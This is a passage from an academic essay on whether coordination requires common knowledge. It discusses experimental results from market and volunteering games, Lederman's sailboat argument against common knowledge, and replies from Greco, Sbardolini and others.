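In the market game, about half of the participants joined with shared knowledge and about 85 percent after the loudspeaker announcement. This difference is hard to explain if everybody thinks only one or two steps ahead. A baker who thinks one step ahead makes buns once she knows that the butcher has heard the price. One who thinks two steps ahead makes them once she also knows that he knows she has heard it. Both would therefore already join at the third order, so the loudspeaker should not increase the number who join. The extra 35 percentage points must come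 from people who think at least three steps ahead, or from people who respond to the loudspeaker in some other way. The second explanation seems more likely, given how badly people did on Wilson and colleagues' five-layer questions.

The gap cannot show whether the loudspeaker gave participants a feeling of publicity, an urge to act or a higher estimate of the butcher's chance of joining. The smaller rise from private to shared knowledge is better evidence about the urge to act, because a messenger delivered the news in both conditions. Participants must therefore have responded to what they learned about the butcher. A direct cue may explain some of the loudspeaker's effect, but it cannot explain this smaller rise.

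The merchants' game is stronger evidence that people reason about other minds. Volunteering fell, rose and fell again as the layers increased, all without a public event. Someone who responded only to announcements, or who only distinguished public from non-public facts, would have treated the second, third and fourth orders alike. De Freitas and colleagues' explanation combines a feeling of publicity with a limited ability to follow layers, and the result shows that it needs both.

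It also suggests that some people think further ahead than the market game implies. Suppose the simplest merchant volunteers whenever he hears of the need, and every other merchant expects a partner who thinks one step less. A merchant who thinks one step ahead shirks at the second, third and fourth orders, because the other merchant has heard and she expects him to volunteer. One who thinks two steps ahead shirks at the second order and volunteers at the third and fourth. Only a merchant who thinks three steps ahead produces the last fall in volunteering. Few participants in the market game seem to have reasoned exactly two steps, so either the merchants' story made the layers easier to use or something else caused that fall. Counting layers and reasoning in steps are hard to separate here, because each added layer requires one more step.

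Publicity had much smaller effects in the money games. It lowered the average cut-off by 3.6 points in the currency-attack game and raised giving by five to seven percentage points in the threshold game. We would expect larger effects if publicity had a strong pull of its own. The estimated-chance explanation accounts for the small effects most easily, because players with private signals already knew that everyone had a similar number, and many people in the threshold game gave regardless of what they knew. But the results do not rule out a feeling of publicity. Players may feel that a number close to everybody else's is public enough, and in Fehr and colleagues' game, two thirds of the effect of more closely matched signals came as the signals approached full publicity.

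About 90 percent of players in the Canteen Dilemma went to the canteen at 8:40, without an announcement or common knowledge. People therefore do not need a public event to act together with confidence. Those who think common knowledge is a distinct mental category can reply that players mistook a few layers of shared knowledge for common knowledge, a mistake De Freitas and colleagues call recursion extrapolation. This may be true, but it makes their view hard to refute unless they can predict when people will make the mistake. The other explanations do not require such a mistake, because a player who expected most colleagues to choose the canteen at 8:40 was right.

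The estimated-chance explanation is the only one whose simple form is consistent with all four findings. It has an unfair advantage, though, because it does not specify where the estimates come from. A person could form them by counting layers, thinking a few steps ahead or noticing that an event is public.

### Separating a feeling from a good bet

A loudspeaker announcement can make a fact feel public and also raise a player's estimate of how likely her partner is to join. To separate these effects, an experimenter would have to hold that estimate constant and vary only the publicity.

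Suppose the safe choice pays $9 and joint action pays $15, so that a player should join if her partner is more than 60 percent likely to. The experimenter first runs the market game with many people and stores their decisions. Each later participant learns how many people in a set of 20 joined, then plays against one of those 20 stored decisions, which a computer picks at random. The experimenter selects the sets so that 16 people joined in the sets shown to half of the participants and eight joined in those shown to the rest. Within each half, some participants hear the price from a loudspeaker and face people who heard it too. Others learn the price with second-order knowledge and face people who had only private knowledge of it.

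Joining now earns an average of $12 when 16 of the 20 joined and $6 when eight did. If publicity works only by changing participants' estimates of the chance that others join, they should join in the first case and refuse in the second, whether or not they heard a loudspeaker announcement. If common knowledge itself makes people more willing to join, more of them should join with the announcement than without it at the same known odds, perhaps even when they can expect to earn less by joining.

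Giving players exact odds might mask a feeling that would otherwise influence them. The experimenter should therefore have another group play without the odds, to check that the usual gap appears. A difference at equal odds could still come either from a feeling of having common knowledge or merely from an urge to respond to announcements. The version in which each player has reason to think the other is out of town would help distinguish these explanations.

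### Lederman's case against common knowledge

All five explanations concern how people respond to public events, and none requires those events to produce common knowledge in the strict sense. In *Uncommon Knowledge*, Lederman argues that public events do not produce it, and suggests that people may never have it.

Lederman imagines two contestants, Roman and Columba, playing for money. Their hosts show them a toy boat with a 100 cm mast, then a sailboat with a 300 cm mast, and each contestant decides whether to press a button. If the second mast is taller and both press, each wins $1,000. Anyone who presses alone, or when the second mast is not taller, pays $100. Both contestants are ideal reasoners, and this is public between them. Lederman uses the case to argue against the view that whatever is public among such people must be common knowledge.

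- People judge heights imperfectly. Lederman supposes that when two masts differ by 3 percent, people pick the taller one correctly 80 percent of the time. That is too unreliable to count as knowledge, just as nobody knows that a coin with an 80 percent bias will land heads.
- Each step of the sailboat chain, from how the mast looks to one contestant to how it may look to the other, can therefore lower it by 3 percent, first to 291 cm and then to about 282 cm.
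- The hosts have explained these facts about eyesight to both contestants, so they are public. If public facts are common knowledge, the chain can continue through any number of layers.
- After 37 such steps, the height is about 97 cm, which is shorter than the toy mast.
- A mast that looks 97 cm tall to someone may, for all that person knows, really be 97 cm tall. At the 38th layer, therefore, the contestants no longer know that the mast is taller than the toy, although this is plainly public.

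The argument works even if the contestants know their own minds perfectly, because it needs only a little uncertainty about how things look to the other person. Lederman extends it from height to shape and colour, so that the contestants lack common knowledge even that the sailboat is not a giant piece of canvas. A series of small differences in colour, size and shape can also lead from a person to something that looks like a rock. Since a rock knows nothing, the contestants would then have no common knowledge at all. These extensions need strong assumptions about what people have publicly learned. Lederman accepts that they do not prove that common knowledge never occurs, but thinks they remove the main reason for believing in it.

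Replacing knowledge with high probability does not obviously help. Theorems about common *p*-belief typically assume that players are commonly certain of other things, such as the payoffs and each other's rationality. Lederman argues that anyone who accepts those assumptions should also allow common certainty about the limits of eyesight, and a similar chain of reasoning then undermines common *p*-belief. This does not affect the simpler claim that a baker acts on her own estimate of what the butcher will do, because that estimate is a single probability and doesn't require beliefs about the butcher's beliefs.

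### Coordination from experience

Roman and Columba should obviously press their buttons, and Lederman explains why without appealing to common knowledge. People who walk towards each other on a street usually avoid a collision, and someone who passes the soup at dinner usually doesn't drop it. More generally, when people have looked at something together, checked that the others were looking, and could see which actions would be best for everyone, they have usually done their part. Roman can expect the same of Columba, even in an unfamiliar game show, for much the same reason that he can work an unfamiliar stove.

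This is close to the direct-cue explanation, except that people have learned the cue and use it to predict one another. Lederman cites psychological research in which distracted people tended to err by coordinating when they shouldn't, rather than by missing chances to coordinate. We would expect this if coordinating were the easy response and thinking about other people's minds came later.

The sailboat game is a weak test of whether coordination needs common knowledge, because pressing is such a good bet. A contestant who presses gains $1,000 if the other does too and loses $100 if not, so pressing is worthwhile if she thinks the chance that her partner will press is above about 9 percent. The baker may need much more confidence. Lederman's general point is stronger than the example, because two rational players could have common knowledge of the payoffs and of the mast's height and still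 both choose not to press.

### Greco's defence and later replies

Greco wrote in 2014 that if the arguments against common knowledge are sound, researchers must reject the explanations in linguistics and economics that rely on it. *Who's afraid of common knowledge?* (Sbardolini, 2024) quotes this remark alongside the 2019 review's claim that common knowledge is "needed" for coordination. Greco took the prospect of losing these explanations as a reason to doubt the arguments. Lederman replies that the evidence tends to count against models that assume common knowledge, and that such models are popular largely because they led to elegant results.

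Greco's later book defends common knowledge as part of what he calls modest modelling. Roussos (2024) explains in *Daniel Greco's Idealization in Epistemology* that a modest modeller is content with several partial models and does not expect one of them to fit every case. Changing the example until a model fails therefore does not show that the model was wrong for its original purpose. In the sailboat case, a modest modeller could assume common knowledge that the mast is taller than the toy to explain why both contestants press, but would need a finer model to predict how closely their guesses about the mast's height would agree.

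This is a sensible way to treat models, but it narrows the disagreement. Lederman can accept that common knowledge is a convenient assumption and still deny that Roman and Columba have it. The reply is a stronger objection to Lederman if, as Greco sometimes suggests, there is no fact about what people know beyond what we attribute to them in useful models. Thorstad warns that many readers will resist that claim, since a person would then have different and even inconsistent beliefs depending on what the modeller wants to explain.

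Other philosophers reject one of the argument's premises. Immerman, whose reply Sbardolini summarises, holds that people sometimes know that something could not look different to the other person. Sbardolini grants that ordinary people lack common knowledge, because they are often ignorant of each other's minds, but thinks ideally rational people have no such ignorance. Models that assume common knowledge would then describe how perfect reasoners could coordinate, but would not predict what anyone actually does. On this view, the low rate of joining in the shared-knowledge conditions would neither confirm nor refute the theory.

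Sbardolini also denies that common knowledge is a harmless simplification like a frictionless surface. Less friction brings a real surface closer to the ideal, but in the electronic mail game more messages bring perfect reasoners no closer to attacking. Common knowledge instead produces a sudden change, like water turning to steam. That result depends on details of the game, however, such as the loss for attacking alone. Lederman adds that coordination becomes possible if the exchange has a fixed maximum length, as every real exchange does.

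Bozdag and Roy, who defend Lewis's version of common knowledge, explain why the chain does not undermine reasons to believe. Roman may have a *conditional* reason: if the mast were 291 cm tall, Columba would have reason to think it might be shorter still. But he has no reason to believe it is 291 cm tall, so the chain never gives him a reason to believe the mast is shorter than the toy.

### Learning at different times

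Gonczarowski and Moses keep the layers of knowledge but tie each person's knowledge to an event involving that person, such as sending or receiving a message. The layers therefore do not all have to be in place at the same time.

A note can be common knowledge between its sender and receiver even if hours pass between sending and reading it. Suppose a carrier pigeon takes seven to eight hours to deliver the note, and pigeons always arrive. When the sender releases the pigeon, she knows that the receiver will know the message when he reads it. When he reads it, he knows that she knew this when she released the pigeon, and so on without end.

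Gonczarowski and Moses replace simultaneity with what they call co-occurrence, which means that in every possible course of events, either both events happen or neither does. Co-occurrence allows a delay of any length between the events, but it fails if there is a real chance that the pigeon gets lost. In a large family of attack games with an infinite penalty for failure, both generals can attack in equilibrium only if a suitable pair of events gives them this kind of common knowledge that conditions are right and that there is time to prepare. When the penalty is finite, common *p*-belief, revised in the same way, replaces common knowledge.

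The new definition does not answer Lederman's argument, which grew out of the older problem about time but concerns how things appear to different people. Even when we ask what Roman knows *as he sees the mast*, he still does not know how tall it looks to Columba as she sees it.

### Whether the experiments bear on the dispute

If Lederman is right, nobody in the loudspeaker conditions had strict common knowledge of the price. Each listener hears an announcement slightly differently, and a chain of small differences in volume and pitch could end with an animal noise instead of words. The loudspeaker's effect would then be an effect of publicity, and it would not prove that strict common knowledge exists.

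The experiments do not refute strict common knowledge either, because even De Freitas and colleagues' 18-layer sentence reaches less than half the depth at which Lederman's chain fails. Participants also judged a story, and a reader can assume that everybody in a story heard exactly the same words.

The experiments show that ordinary people do not always need common knowledge to coordinate. About half of the participants in the market game took the risk with only shared knowledge, and the canteen players met regularly without any announcement. The word "needed" in the 2019 review is therefore too strong, although an announcement clearly helped in the market game. A defender of the review could reply that those who acted on shared knowledge were careless, but that is a claim about what they should have done, not about what coordination requires.

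An experimenter could also test Lederman's own explanation, that people rely on past experience, by having participants play many rounds in which joint action usually succeeds after a private message and usually fails after an announcement. If he is right, participants should come to trust the messages more than the loudspeaker, even in a new story with new partners. If they still preferred the loudspeaker, experience in the laboratory would not be enough to explain its appeal, though habits from a lifetime of announcements might take longer to change. Fehr and colleagues' participants quickly learned to follow a new and meaningless public number, which shows that people either can extend such habits to new signals or don't need them.

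How much the results show about "common knowledge" depends on how it is defined. In Lewis's version, as Bozdag and Roy present it, common knowledge rests on a shared situation that gives people reasons to believe something, such as two people clearly seeing each other and a boat. An experimenter can create or remove such a situation. Under this definition, comparing a loudspeaker with a messenger tests the effect of common knowledge, provided the two conditions do not also differ in simplicity or trust.
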